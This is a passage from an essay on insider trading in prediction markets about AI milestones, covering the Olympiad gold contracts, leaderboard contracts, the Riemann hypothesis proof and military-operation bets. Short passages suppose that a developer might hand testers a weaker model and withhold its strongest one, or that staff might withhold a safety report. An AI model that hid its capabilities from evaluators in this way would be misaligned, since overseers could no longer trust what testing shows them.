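Suppose a researcher knows that a contract will resolve Yes. If nobody catches her, she keeps a profit G. If her employer finds out, she forfeits the profit and suffers a further loss L. With q as the chance of getting caught, the bet is worth making only if

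(1 − q) × G > q × L, which is the same as q < G / (G + L).

The figures below are assumptions, because pay varies widely. The researcher earns $400,000 a year and has $1.5 million in unvested shares. If the company dismisses her, she forfeits the shares and spends a year without work, which costs her $1.9 million. One dismissal in ten leads to prosecution, and she would pay $5 million to avoid it, so the risk of prosecution adds $500,000. Her L is therefore $2.4 million.

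A contractor who helps prepare launch pages has less at stake. He owns no shares and would lose half a year's pay, or $50,000. He faces the same one-in-ten risk of prosecution but puts its cost at $2 million, so his L is $250,000. The table shows, for each of them, the highest chance of getting caught at which the bet still pays.

| Profit | Comparable bet | Researcher | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
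| $220 | All the money on Astra's exam score, had it won | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| $7,000 | The $40,000 bet on OpenAI's browser | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| $16,000 | The bet on Sam Altman's return | 0.7% | 6% |
| $1.2 million | The alleged Google bets | 33% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real chance of getting caught. Unusual Whales flagged 60 wallets in its search of bets on OpenAI, and there is one publicly known dismissal. If every wallet belonged to an insider, no insider had more than one, and OpenAI dismissed nobody else over these bets, the chance was 1 in 60. At those odds, the contractor would trade for any profit above about $4,200, and the researcher for any profit above about $41,000. The first two assumptions are shaky, and enforcement has since become tougher. Still, the reported wins of $7,000 and $16,000 fit people with little to lose much better than they fit senior researchers.

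At a 10% chance of getting caught, the researcher needs a profit of about $267,000 to justify the risk. In Kyle's model, the researcher can make that much on a contract priced at 50 cents only if noise trading has a standard deviation of over a million shares. A sponsor using Hanson's scoring rule would have to be ready to lose about $270,000 to offer that profit.

These sums overstate her expected gain from betting because they assume she is certain to win. If she is 90% sure of a launch date and pays 85 cents, she expects to earn 5 cents a share instead of 15. She can also profit from a breakthrough without betting. If the news raises the value of her company stock by 5%, she gains $75,000 without breaking any rule.

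### Which secrets reach the price

The insiders most likely to trade are contractors, employees about to leave, and friends who hear the news second-hand. A friend has no job at the company to lose, but the rule on tipping can still apply to him. Some people will trade because they expect not to be caught or do not think about the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Spagnuolo had worked at Google for 12 years, so if the allegations are true, a long career there did not deter him.

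The people who prepare a launch, including designers, event staff and marketing agencies, know its date and often the product's name. Far fewer people have seen the results of a dangerous-capability test, and they tend to hold valuable shares and leave traces when they open the files. Prices should therefore reflect launch dates and names more readily than capabilities. Launch details should also reach prices late, because a cautious insider waits until the date is firm. The bets on OpenAI's launches fit this pattern, although the lack of capability contracts also explains part of it.

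Insiders who trade have to choose between profit and concealment, and the bets that work well as warnings are among the riskiest for them to make. Macey and Enriques observe that when a new account takes a six-figure position in a ten-cent contract, others can infer that someone knows something. The employer can also infer that there is a leak. An insider who buys small amounts through several old wallets is safer, but she also gives outsiders much less to notice.

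### Should insiders be free to trade?

Robin Hanson has argued for years that prediction markets are useful because they pay people to reveal what they know, and that a ban on insiders excludes those who know most. Macey and Enriques accept much of this. Share prices help direct investment, and companies need to protect information they paid to produce. An event contract, by contrast, finances nothing, and its only social value is the forecast in its price. Most trading on superior information improves that forecast, so a ban on everyone with non-public information would make it less accurate.

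Mitts and Ofir reply that the knowledge often doesn't belong to the trader. Someone who bets on an unannounced browser, for example, uses an employer's trade secret for private profit. They also object to what they describe as a transfer of money from ordinary bettors to people with secrets. They estimate that trades that look informed earned about $143 million on Polymarket over two years.

The best answer to the objection that insider betting is theft is that an employer can itself forbid the bets, and Macey and Enriques would keep the legal rules against breach of confidence for that purpose. Those rules would protect the employer's secrets without guaranteeing that no bettor faces a better-informed opponent. A ban is harder to enforce when the trader uses an anonymous wallet, because a company can search its own logs but generally needs a court or the authorities to find out who owns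 the wallet.

On fairness, Macey and Enriques point out that bettors join a zero-sum game voluntarily and lose mainly to skilled traders who use public information. If so, removing insiders would not reduce bettors' losses much. But if ordinary bettors believe that every AI contract is rigged, they will leave, and insiders will have nobody to trade with.

The finding about skilled traders also counts against Hanson's case for letting insiders trade. If skilled traders already make prices accurate, banning insiders does little harm. That is plausible for elections and inflation, where there is plenty of public information to analyse. It is much less plausible for a capability jump that a developer has kept secret, because an employee may have seen the result, while the best outside analyst can only estimate how likely it is. Hanson's case is therefore stronger for contracts on such jumps than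 for most of the contracts people trade.

Corruption is a harder problem for him. A manager who has bet against a September launch can find a reason to postpone it. An employee who holds Yes on a contract about a dangerous capability has a motive to train the model toward it, or to withhold a safety report until she has finished buying. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective raises a related concern, that bets on military markets can endanger an operation.

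Macey and Enriques compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which gives the buyer an interest in the stranger's death. The law refuses to recognise those policies even when no one has been murdered. Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcomes traders can influence, and contracts that strongly tempt people to disclose secrets. Contracts on the release dates of AI models seem to fit both descriptions, so the proposal could remove most of the contracts on which suspected AI insiders have traded. Contracts on dangerous capabilities are a harder case, because Macey and Enriques assume that little is lost when an excluded contract disappears, but advance notice of a serious danger could be worth a great deal.

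### An exemption for dangerous capabilities

A legislature could try to keep that benefit by exempting trades on safety-relevant information. Ruling out prosecution alone would change little, because the researcher's loss would only fall from $2.4 million to $1.9 million. On a $100,000 profit, she could then accept a 5% chance of getting caught, up from 4%. The law would also have to protect her job and shares. With both protections, she would have little reason to refuse even the $29,400 available under Hanson's rule when b is $10,000.

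The exemption would need narrow limits, because an employee could describe almost any impressive result as relevant to safety. Astra's hacking ability, for example, was both a public danger and a commercial secret. A regulator could avoid arguments over what qualifies by approving specific contracts in advance, such as one on whether a named developer will confirm by 30 June that a model has reached the developer's "Critical" cyber threshold. Traders would register privately with the regulator, which could then exclude anyone who runs the tests or decides what to announce. Those exclusions would reduce the risk of corruption, but they would also keep out some of the people who know most.

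AI company employees might be able to bet legally without a new law, because liability under Rule 180.1 depends on breach of a duty. A company that authorised its staff to bet on approved contracts would probably remove the breach, though the exchanges would also have to waive their own bans on trading by those employees. Companies have a strong reason to refuse, however, because competitors can read the price as easily as a safety agency can.

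A government with the power to override that refusal could instead require the company to report dangerous capabilities. A report would cost less than a subsidised market and could explain what the model does, which a price cannot. The exemption is therefore most useful where a government doubts that companies will report honestly and wants employees to be able to earn money by contradicting them.

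## The 2025 Olympiad gold medal and what AI contracts pay on

An employee who accepts the legal risk still needs a contract that pays on what she knows. In July 2025 several contracts seemed to do this. Going by their titles, they paid on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Gold that year required 35 of the 42 points. On Saturday 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five problems and scored exactly 35. Google DeepMind announced the same score on Monday 21 July. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that prediction market prices had implied a gold medal was unlikely.

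### Prices while the result was secret

The students sat the exams on 15 and 16 July, so the labs knew their results privately for at most about four days. Few people inside OpenAI knew. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* names three people behind the model. One of them, Noam Brown, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that lab staff usually know the frontier "months before anyone else", but that this result surprised even many OpenAI researchers. Some outsiders also knew, because three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and Olympiad officials graded Google's. The companies that were cooperating with the organisers met them on 16 July and agreed to delay their announcements.

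The contract with the most traders, about 2,900, was *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, which uses play money called mana. Its price was above 80% in early 2025 and 45% on or shortly before 12 July. Traders recalled prices between 26% and 40% just before OpenAI's announcement. A smaller Manifold contract, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had fallen from 52% to 38% by about 9 July.

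So the price of the main contract was falling while insiders knew the answer. Traders had not heard of any lab making an attempt, and publicly available AI models did badly on the new problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 31% of the points. If anyone with inside knowledge was buying Yes, they did not buy enough to outweigh this public evidence.

Play money gives insiders little reason to bet, which may explain their absence, but some have bet anyway. On an earlier Manifold contract about a public statement on AI risk, one user later said he had seen the letter, its signatories and its release date in advance, and that he and two friends had bet heavily on Yes. Outsiders can also suspect inside knowledge where there is none. In the Olympiad contract, one trader on Manifold staked 500 mana on No after hearing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, and suggested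 that Tao "might have inside information".

Careful public analysis predicted the gold medal better than the market did. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes a forecast that gave AlphaProof, Google's system for writing computer-checkable proofs, a 70% chance of gold. Nearly all of that 70% came from the chance that the problems would suit AlphaProof. The forecast was wrong about the type of system, since both winning models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

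### Right about the medal, wrong about the contract

Polymarket's 2025 real-money contract also had a title about an AI winning gold, but it paid on a different question. It drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, it paid Yes if either of two sources showed by 31 December that an AI had won its challenge or prize: the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize.

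The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open source before the first day of the Olympiad. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had years earlier called such a rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast fail even when the capability existed. OpenAI's model was a private experiment, and the company said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The AIMO Prize offered no way around the problem, because its $5 million award was still unclaimed in June 2026. Late trades in the Polymarket contract priced No at 99.9 cents, so it almost certainly resolved No.

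Polymarket's price during the four secret days is unknown. In the spring, a trader on Manifold said real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the open-source rule explained the gap. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* also shows about 30 cents, on a volume of $88,019. That contract required verification from the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize.

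Suppose an OpenAI engineer had bought 10,000 Yes shares on Polymarket at 30 cents on 17 July. He would have been right about the model but lost $3,000, unless he sold after the announcement to someone who had not read the rules. An outsider who had read the rules could have bought 10,000 No shares at 70 cents and made $3,000 without knowing anything about OpenAI's research.

The same event produced opposite payouts elsewhere too:

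| Contract | Condition for Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | One of two prize bodies shows that an AI won | Last trades at 99.9¢ for No |
| Kalshi | The prize bodies verify a gold medal | Unconfirmed |
| Manifold, main contract | Either of two named judges accepts that an AI earned gold | Unconfirmed, probably Yes |
| Manifold, one-month contract | Reliable publications report a gold score within a month | Unconfirmed, but the reported results fit |
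| Manifold, public-access contract | People outside the lab can get gold-level answers from an AI | No, on 29 July |
| Manifold, list of Olympiads | An AI wins gold in 2025 | Yes |

The last row comes from Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, where a comment cites Google's announcement. The creator of the public-access contract had to rule on a paper's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, reached gold with the right prompts. He rejected the claim because the researchers had given the model hints, according to Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025). He was confident enough to offer Yes bettors double their lost winnings if the same prompts earned the models available in 2025 gold or nearly gold in 2026.

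A Yes would not have proved much about capability either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where the hardest problems rate about 50. The five problems the models solved rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. In May, Google's AI had already solved a problem rated 30, so Epoch concluded that the medal showed better reliability but no new kind of reasoning. With one more hard problem, the same models could have missed gold, in which case every contract in the table would have paid No.

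### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a 2026 version in November 2025 that named the same two prize bodies. Hardly anyone traded it. In April 2026, Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* listed Yes at 78 cents after a day with $1.82 in trades. In May, a buyer spent $20, paying about 71 cents for most of the shares and 83 cents for the rest, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. By June the price was 82 cents, and 99 traders had traded a total of $6,000.

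AI systems then did better than ever, but the price collapsed. According to the summary of the July Olympiad on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* page, official graders gave perfect scores to models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored 42 out of 42 in independent tests. The page lists the chance of Yes at between 15% and 22%. Either prize body could still declare a winner before the contract ends on 31 December 2026, but traders don't expect it.

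Someone watching only the price would have concluded that AI failed at the Olympiad. The traders who paid 82 cents in June had probably read the title and skipped the rules, even though the 2025 contract had just shown that the rules could decide the payout. Around the same time, Orrery listed a separate contract on whether an AI would win the $5 million AIMO Prize before August. Its price was roughly zero, and it had no recorded volume. One account kept buying No on the medal contract at 17 or 18 cents, but in about a week it found sellers for only 71 shares, at a total cost of $13. The price stayed wrong because there was too little money on the other side for anyone to earn much by reading the rules.

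### Contracts settled by a leaderboard

The monthly contracts on which company has the "best AI model" attract much more money. For the contracts ending in June 2026, Struct lists $1.85 million in trading volume on Anthropic and $804,000 on OpenAI. These contracts pay out according to the Arena leaderboard, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A 10-point lead means that voters prefer the leader in about 51.4% of direct comparisons.

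A contract pays the full dollar even if the lead is that small, or if there is no lead. Orrery's *Will Anthropic have the best Math AI model* gives the rules for a contract on the Arena's mathematics ranking at noon on 30 April 2026. If two companies tied, the one that came first in the alphabet would win, so Anthropic would beat OpenAI. The rules also specified scores without "style control", the Arena's correction for voters' preference for long and neatly formatted answers, so a model could rank first partly because of its presentation.

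The price of Yes for Anthropic in that contract went from 8 cents to 83 and then down to 33 within about two days, less than a week before the deadline. Much of the fall, from 79 cents to 41, came in two hours. The matching contract on OpenAI had risen to 68 cents. Nothing in the trading record explains the swings. A new entry on the leaderboard could have caused them, but so could a few thousand dollars of trading, since offers in the order book totalled only $14,700. The relative mathematical ability of the two companies' models is unlikely to have changed that much in an evening.

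Insiders can have useful information about leaderboard contracts. An employee who knows that her company will enter a stronger model before the deadline can buy Yes, though she is mostly betting on a launch date. Outsiders who vote often enough may also see a code-named test model and judge its answers before its score appears. A developer that receives the votes on its own test model knows far more precisely where it will rank. If the price rises before a launch, the buyers may be employees with the voting data or hobbyists who recognised a good anonymous model.

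Neither group is betting on the capabilities that worry safety researchers. Voters compare two answers to a prompt they wrote, so they learn little about whether a model could break into a guarded network or deceive its testers.

### How secrecy holds the price down

A contract on a dangerous capability pays only if three things happen: the capability exists by the deadline, the public learns of it in time, and the rules accept the evidence. Its fair price is the product

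P(exists) × P(made public in time, if it exists) × P(rules accept it, if public).

Suppose outsiders put these at 20%, 40% and 80%. The fair price is their product, 6.4 cents. An insider who has seen the capability can replace the 20% with 100%. If she knows no more than outsiders about the other two, the contract is worth 32 cents to her, and she stops buying at that price. An agency that treats any price above 50 cents as an alarm would not be alerted, even though the insider is certain the capability exists. If she also knows that her employer plans to announce nothing before the deadline, she has reason to sell instead.

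One trader in the Olympiad contracts suggested on Manifold in early 2025 that a developer might keep a gold-medal AI secret for longer if people saw it as a close precursor of much more powerful systems. Both companies announced their results within days, since a medal is good publicity. Dangerous abilities attract less welcome attention, though OpenAI did disclose Astra's hacking skills.

Forecasters can also overestimate secrecy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons some forecasters gave, Epoch thinks many expected labs to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. A low price on a hacking contract could therefore mean that traders doubt the capability or that they doubt labs will report it. A safety agency would need to respond differently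 in each case.

### Two ways to word a contract on hacking

A badly worded contract might read, "Will an AI be able to carry out a serious cyberattack by 30 June 2027?" This wording leaves unclear which attacks are serious, how much human help is allowed, and whether a private test counts. If a lab's model had the ability in May and the lab kept quiet until August, the contract would pay out on No.

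The main Manifold contract is better worded. It grew out of a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano later explained what he would accept. The developer had to have built the AI and chosen its settings before the exam, so that it could not try a hundred systems and report the one that won. The AI had to keep to the students' time limits, and if nobody would disclose how long an expensive system had run, he would assume it had run too long. Most importantly, the AI had to exist before the exam, but the announcement could come afterwards.

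Applied to hacking, those ideas give something like this:

> The contract pays Yes if a named testing institute reports by 31 December 2027 that a model broke into its standard test network without human help in at least 5 of 10 attempts of up to 24 hours each. The model must have been completed by 30 June 2027 but need not have been released. The contract pays No if the institute tested such models from all three named developers and none succeeded. Otherwise, all traders get their stakes back.

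The separate dates give the news six months to come out, but the refund matters even more. In the earlier example, the insider stopped buying at 32 cents because she would lose her stake if her employer announced nothing. With a refund, she would lose only the use of her money in the meantime, so she can keep buying up to 80 cents, and the price can rise high enough to set off the alarm.

A developer could still defeat this contract by submitting a weaker model and withholding its best one. The institute would find no dangerous ability, the contract would pay No, and the insider would lose. A stricter rule could require the strongest model, but the institute would have to rely on the developer to identify it.

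### Would a trusted judge help?

One reply is that no wording can cover every case, so a trusted judge should decide what the question meant. The main Manifold contract worked this way and would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged the achievement. In early 2025, traders argued over whether it would count if a newer model solved the 2024 Olympiad's problems. During the argument, one trader bet 10,000 mana on No and another bet 5,000 on Yes. Christiano then settled the question by writing that he would count only the 2025 contest. This narrower reading may explain part of the contract's later fall from above 80%.

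But traders then have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what the AI will do. Christiano was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Tao, who would be at least as credible a judge of mathematics, declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. He pointed out that extra time, hints or a choice among many attempts could lift a student from no medal to gold. If Tao had been the judge, OpenAI's announcement might not have been enough. Manifold seems to have had doubts about the contract too. It closed a version with cash prizes, and when a trader asked why, the reply was that the criteria were "not really good enough" for one.

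Even a judge who is good at settling disputes over a contract's wording can't rule on a model they have never heard of. To do that, the judge would need the legal power to inspect every developer's unreleased models. A judge with that power would learn of a dangerous capability directly and could warn the government without a market. The market would then be useful only before the inspection, while employees know about the capability and the judge does not. That period could still last weeks or months, and employees would have good reason to expect a payout if inspections were reliable. Inspections would also make insiders of the judge's own staff.

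A contract on whether an AI has proved a famous open problem in mathematics needs less of this machinery, because a computer can check the proof.

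## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the forecasts before it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of all 17 million lines that finished without errors the next day. An exchange could therefore have settled a contract on the proof almost at once, but no real-money contract on the Riemann hypothesis itself is known. The best-known public forecast was for 2035.

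### Five days of secrecy

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline that Alpöge released with the proof. The timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that includes the original. OpenAI's result built on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov that proves a simpler version of the hypothesis, and the new proof is also derived from that argument.

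| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| August | An unreleased Claude improves an old result related to the hypothesis | The public |
| 6 October | OpenAI announces its result based on Stepanov's argument | The public |
| About 19 October | Alpöge finds a new proof of related theorems and expects the hypothesis to fall | Alpöge, perhaps some colleagues |
| 16 November | Alpöge and Claude have the generalized result | A small group |
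| 20 November | Alpöge publishes | The public |

The last step came late on Sunday night, and Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) suggests that the company's stock market listing that week made the timing delicate. Other company leaders and a few mathematicians Alpöge trusted also knew. He thanked 17 people by name but did not say when any of them heard. A reasonable guess is that one or two dozen insiders knew, far fewer than the few hundred who might know about a coming product. They were certain of the result for less than five days, although Alpöge had expected it for about a month.

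### What Metaculus missed

Just before the announcement, Metaculus's projected date for a proof was 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz warns against treating 2035 as what forecasters believed in November, because many of them rarely update their numbers and their old entries still count.

Suppose 100 people each name one year. Sixty last answered in the spring, and their answers are spread evenly from 2031 to 2060. The other forty answered in October, after months of AI proofs, and theirs are spread evenly from 2027 to 2036. The median of all 100 answers is 2036, but the median of the October answers falls between 2031 and 2032. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which would narrow this gap but not close it.

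So the stale entries exaggerated the miss, but it was still large. If the monthly chance of a proof is constant, a median nine years away implies a chance of about 0.6% for the next month, and a median five years away implies about 1.1%, both too low to have alarmed anyone.

The projected date had moved at least five years closer in the about four months since July, and that shift was more informative than the date itself. Forecasters who have fully absorbed the public evidence should be as likely to move their date later as earlier, so a large shift in one direction suggests that they were lagging behind events. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, but an outsider who noticed the shift could have discounted the 2035 figure without any inside information.

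Claude's own forecast was worse. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, posted an answer in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even a median forecast of 2035 implies about a 0.8% chance of a proof within 40 days, assuming a steady rate. Mowshowitz says Claude's biggest error was failing to treat the question as a hint that somebody might already have a proof. If the 40 days ran to the end of the year, they began on 21 November, when the proof was public.

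### Contracts on the prize

The nearest real-money contracts paid on the award of a Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, has offered $1 million since 2000 for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces the rules of Kalshi's contract, which pays Yes holders only if the institute officially announces an award. But the institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in an approved publication, and mathematicians must also generally accept the solution.

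Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, lists the prices for spring 2026, and Solflare gives those for June.

| Award before | Spring price | June price | Could a proof from November 2026 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6¢ | 3¢ | No |
| 2028 | 16¢ | 13¢ | No |
| 2029 | 21¢ | 33¢ | Only with almost immediate publication |
| 2030 | 33¢ | 38¢ | Yes |
| 2035 | 57¢ | 58¢ | Yes |

An award before 2028 would have required somebody to publish a solution before 2026, and nobody had. The people who paid 13 cents for the contract in June made the same mistake as the buyers of the Olympiad contracts, who read the title and not the rules.

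Suppose an Anthropic employee learned of the proof on 16 November and put the chance of an award before 2030 at 60%. If she had bought 5,000 Yes shares at an average of 45 cents, her expected profit would have been $750, and she might have had to wait three years for the payout. She might not have found enough sellers, since Octagon AI gives a total volume of only 5,537 contracts by the spring. She would also have broken Kalshi's rules, which bar anyone with material non-public information from trading this contract.

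Her 60% may even have been too high. In December the institute said that a computer check alone does not earn the prize and that mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

Prices in this market could also jump for no good reason. In February 2026, the price of a contract on an award before 2028 rose from 12 cents to 40 and fell to 16 within about a week, though nobody had solved anything. The contract's price between 16 and 20 November is unknown, and there are no known suspicious trades.

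Polymarket's 2025 contract had looser terms, since it also paid if the institute merely announced that somebody had solved one of the problems. It drew 228 traders and $50,000 in volume, according to Struct, and expired at the end of 2025, apparently without a successor. On Manifold, a play-money site, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* stood at 50% in February 2026, but its deadline was too distant for that figure to reveal much about the coming autumn.

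An exchange could easily have written a better contract, one that quoted the hypothesis in Lean and paid Yes once two independent programs accepted a proof of that exact statement. Rubinstein ran a check of this kind. He compiled every file, listed the assumptions behind the theorems, and checked the proof with Lean's core program and a separately written one. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, but an exchange could have settled that before trading began.

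### The P versus NP jump

After the proof became public, it did move the price of a contract on another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Kalshi had a series of contracts on whether somebody would settle the question by successive deadlines. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted on 25 November, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, observed that the price of the contract on a solution before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in a week.

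A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. The Riemann proof could justify such a large revision. AI's earlier successes might have come on famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this explanation no longer works, because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If AI can solve the problem that people chose as the hard test, traders should raise their estimates of its chances on the other problems.

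The proof may not have justified so large a jump. Alpöge and Claude extended an argument that already worked for a simpler version of the hypothesis, but researchers have shown that several standard methods cannot settle P versus NP, so a solver would probably need a newer idea. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he also thinks 5% was too low and has no strong view on the new price for 2028.

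Some buyers may instead have suspected that an AI lab already had an answer. McKenzie said he had placed no trades, partly because he doubted his "whisper network" was better than the marginal buyer's. Even someone who thinks 50% is absurdly high has reason to hesitate before selling to a buyer who might have a friend at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The prices for different deadlines give some evidence about which of these explanations is right. On 25 November, traders gave a 16% chance of a verified answer before 2027, which was 37 days away. If the price for 2028 was 50%, they gave about a 40% chance of one during 2027, assuming none came sooner. That is roughly 5% for each 37-day stretch of 2027. Traders therefore thought a verified answer was about three times as likely in the next five weeks as in a typical five weeks of the following year.

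Traders who had only learned that AI was improving fast should have expected the chance of a proof to grow over time. Traders who suspected that someone had a finished proof would have raised the price for the nearest deadline most, which fits the prices better. But Kalshi's bettors also tend to overpay for Yes, which could produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low, so careless pricing is at least as likely as a leak. The last known prices are from 25 November, and P versus NP was still open in early December.

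This contract also offers the only hint of whether anyone traded on the Riemann secret. An insider who foresaw the public reaction could have bought 10,000 Yes shares at 5 cents for $500 and sold them at 50 cents a few days later for a profit of $4,500, whether or not P versus NP was ever solved. McKenzie's 5% refers to "last week", roughly when the proof was secret. If he was right about the timing, insiders did not buy enough to move the price. But one casual remark is weak evidence, and the number of shares on offer is unknown.

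### Rumours about Navier–Stokes

Another AI proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations, leaked before OpenAI announced it on 8 September. These equations describe the flow of fluids, and the Millennium problem asks whether their solutions can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem on 28 August, and that within 88 hours they proved that solutions can break down. Insiders therefore knew the answer about a week before the announcement.

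Scientific American reports that mathematicians were already sharing rumours online about where the proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. The dispute gave people outside the company a reason to talk, whereas Alpöge's later circle was small and had no similar dispute.

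An outsider could therefore have had some warning without a market, but would have struggled to know which rumours to trust. A commenter quoted in The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) recalled that the first rumour had credited Anthropic with proofs of both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture. After OpenAI's announcement, a viral post claimed that OpenAI had nearly verified a proof of Hodge and that either OpenAI or Anthropic was close to settling the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Of the three problems named in these rumours, only Navier–Stokes had been solved by late November. None of the rumours mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was the next problem to be solved.

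Prices might have helped people tell true rumours from false ones, because traders risk money on a rumour, unlike people who only repeat it. But no prices from the days around the announcement are known, so it is unclear whether they moved before or after the rumours.

An OpenAI employee would also have had trouble with the wording of Kalshi's prize contract. It requires "a positive proof as originally stated" and excludes a disproof, but OpenAI had shown that the equations can fail. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers both proofs and disproofs for Navier–Stokes, so it could award the prize while traders still disputed whether the contract pays out.

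### Why no price gave a warning

The simplest explanation for the lack of a direct price signal, and a sufficient one, is that nobody outside the laboratories had offered a contract that paid out on the proof itself. Metaculus had a question about the Riemann hypothesis, but an insider could earn nothing there. Kalshi's contract was on the prize, which would come years after the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement, a million-dollar prize, and a reputation as a test for AI. If the exchanges failed to offer a useful contract even on that, they are unlikely to have one ready for an obscure ability that only a developer's staff have thought to test. Listing contracts on well-known problems in advance would take little effort, but it would not help with a capability that nobody outside the developer expects.

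A second explanation is that even insiders learned too late. A contract price based on certain knowledge of the proof could have given at most five days' notice. In Kyle's model of continuous trading, if a single insider had begun buying early on Monday, half of the original uncertainty would have remained in the price on Wednesday. The signal would have become clear perhaps a day before the announcement.

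Alpöge could have traded on his growing confidence from mid-October, but he might have been wrong. The August result shows that Anthropic's staff knew even earlier that their unreleased model was good at this kind of mathematics. A contract on a broader ability, such as solving any problem from a published list, could have reflected that knowledge sooner.

Another reason for the short delay was that the result was in mathematics. Alpöge badly wanted to publish, and mathematicians gain credit by announcing first. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model would have reasons to wait, so employees might know about it for months. The Riemann case is therefore weak evidence of how much notice a market could give of such an ability.

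Insiders might have stayed away even from a good contract. If a sponsor had used Hanson's rule with b at $10,000, an employee who moved the price from 1% to 95% would have earned about $45,500. The researcher in the earlier example, who stood to lose $2.4 million if caught, would have taken that bet only if she put her chance of getting caught below 1.9%. Perhaps twenty people knew the secret, so her employer would have had few suspects. She might also have owned Anthropic shares, which had just begun trading and would have given her another way to gain from good news.

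The price of the P versus NP contract is consistent with insiders not trading, but that contract was only an indirect bet on the Riemann proof. Exchanges listed contracts on some military operations that were still secret, which allows a more direct test.

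## Bets on secret military operations as a test of early warning

Military operations offer the best-measured test of whether a secret held by a few people affects market prices early enough to serve as a warning. The planners know the target in advance and usually the date, they risk prison if they leak, and reporters can establish when the secret came out. Polymarket lists contracts on many operations before they happen, so insiders can bet on them and have plenty of people to trade against. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reports that users bet $425.4 million on geopolitical questions in the week ending 1 March 2026, about 17 times what the Asterisk essay counted for all contracts on AI.

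### A soldier's bets on Maduro's capture

Before dawn on 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* sets out the case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had allegedly helped to plan the raid since about 8 December. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and bought only Yes shares, in contracts on whether US forces would enter Venezuela, the US would invade, Maduro would leave power or President Trump would invoke war powers by 31 January. According to ABC News, which cites the indictment, he spent about $33,934 on 13 trades and made a profit of about $409,881.

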